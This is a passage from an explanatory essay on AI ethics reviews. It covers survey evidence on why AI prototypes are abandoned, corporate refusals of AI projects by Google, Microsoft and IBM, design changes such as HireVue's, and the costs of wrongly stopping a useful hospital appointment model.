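The two sets look so different largely because of how the cases got into them. People report a system to an incident database when it has caused harm or controversy, so ethical concerns are bound to be common there. Of the 91 organisations, 77 abandoned their system only after deployment, so ethical concerns could have stopped a system before deployment in at most 14 cases.

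The survey is more relevant to a proof of concept, because 11 of its 12 projects ended at a stage other than deployment. Ethical concerns contributed to ending two of those 11. One was the fishing-vessel project, where people raised concerns about discrimination, privacy and human control, but the unmeasurable target and advice from stakeholders also counted against it. The other was a language model to support software engineers. The respondent ticked reasons in all six categories, and the ethical reason was only a general concern about AI.

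Chappidi and Singh did not ask which reason was decisive, so the survey doesn't show whether ethics alone would have ended either project. With so few cases, the true share could be much higher or lower than two in 11. But the survey suggests that teams usually abandon prototypes for practical reasons, and most respondents reported no formal process for deciding.

Official explanations can also be incomplete. Critics of Alpaca, a Stanford University language model, had raised concerns about misinformation, but a spokesperson explaining why Stanford took it offline mentioned only the cost of running it. Chappidi and Singh see an opportunity in this attention to cost, because an organisation that ignores an ethical objection may still respond to an estimate of what a lawsuit or a failed launch would cost.

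### Projects that companies turned down

Large companies have sometimes refused work on ethical grounds. Reuters reported several examples from Google, Microsoft and IBM in September 2021 (reprinted in Claims Journal, 2021). After weeks of discussion, Google's cloud unit declined to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to, because the system might perpetuate racial, gender and other biases. Google also blocked new features for analysing emotions, and IBM rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

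Microsoft restricted software that imitates voices. According to Euronews (2021), the company had to weigh the software's value to people with impaired speech against the risk of political deepfakes.

These cases show that a panel of executives can turn away paying customers. But the examples came from interviews with the companies' own AI ethics chiefs, who had reason to mention their best decisions, and a handful of refusals means little without the number of projects the panels approved. Google turned down the lending project while it was still an idea, so no prototype failed review in that case. The language-model project in Chappidi and Singh's survey is a newer example, but its company is anonymous and ethics played a minor part in what happened.

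### Do reviews stop too little or too much?

Critics can fairly object that ethics reviews rarely stop projects, and the survey partly supports them. Defenders reply that reviews change designs, which a count of stopped projects would not show. Microsoft's restriction on voice software is one example. The hospital's review would also count as an approval, although it kept patients out of double-booked slots.

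A design change does not always resolve the objection, though. The recruitment software company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm and kept the rest. That would satisfy somebody who objected to judging applicants by their faces, but not somebody who objected to algorithms screening applicants at all. A team that claims a review changed its design should be able to say which objection the change was meant to address.

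Stopping a useful system can also harm patients. If the hospital has 100,000 appointments a year and the model performs as it did in the test, it would correctly flag about 6,900 missed visits. If calls prevented a quarter of those, each year of needless delay would mean about 1,700 more missed visits, some of them by people with serious illnesses. Approving double-booking too easily, however, would put about 9,300 patients a year who do turn up into shared slots. NIST warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, and banning both uses would be an example, because patients would lose the benefit of the calls.

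Wrong approvals are easier to notice than wrong refusals, because a harmful system may end up in an incident database, but nobody reports an appointment that a patient would have kept if somebody had called. An organisation that stops or pauses a project should therefore keep measuring the problem the model was meant to solve. If the hospital had refused to approve the calls and patients kept missing visits at the same rate, it would have reason to reconsider the decision.
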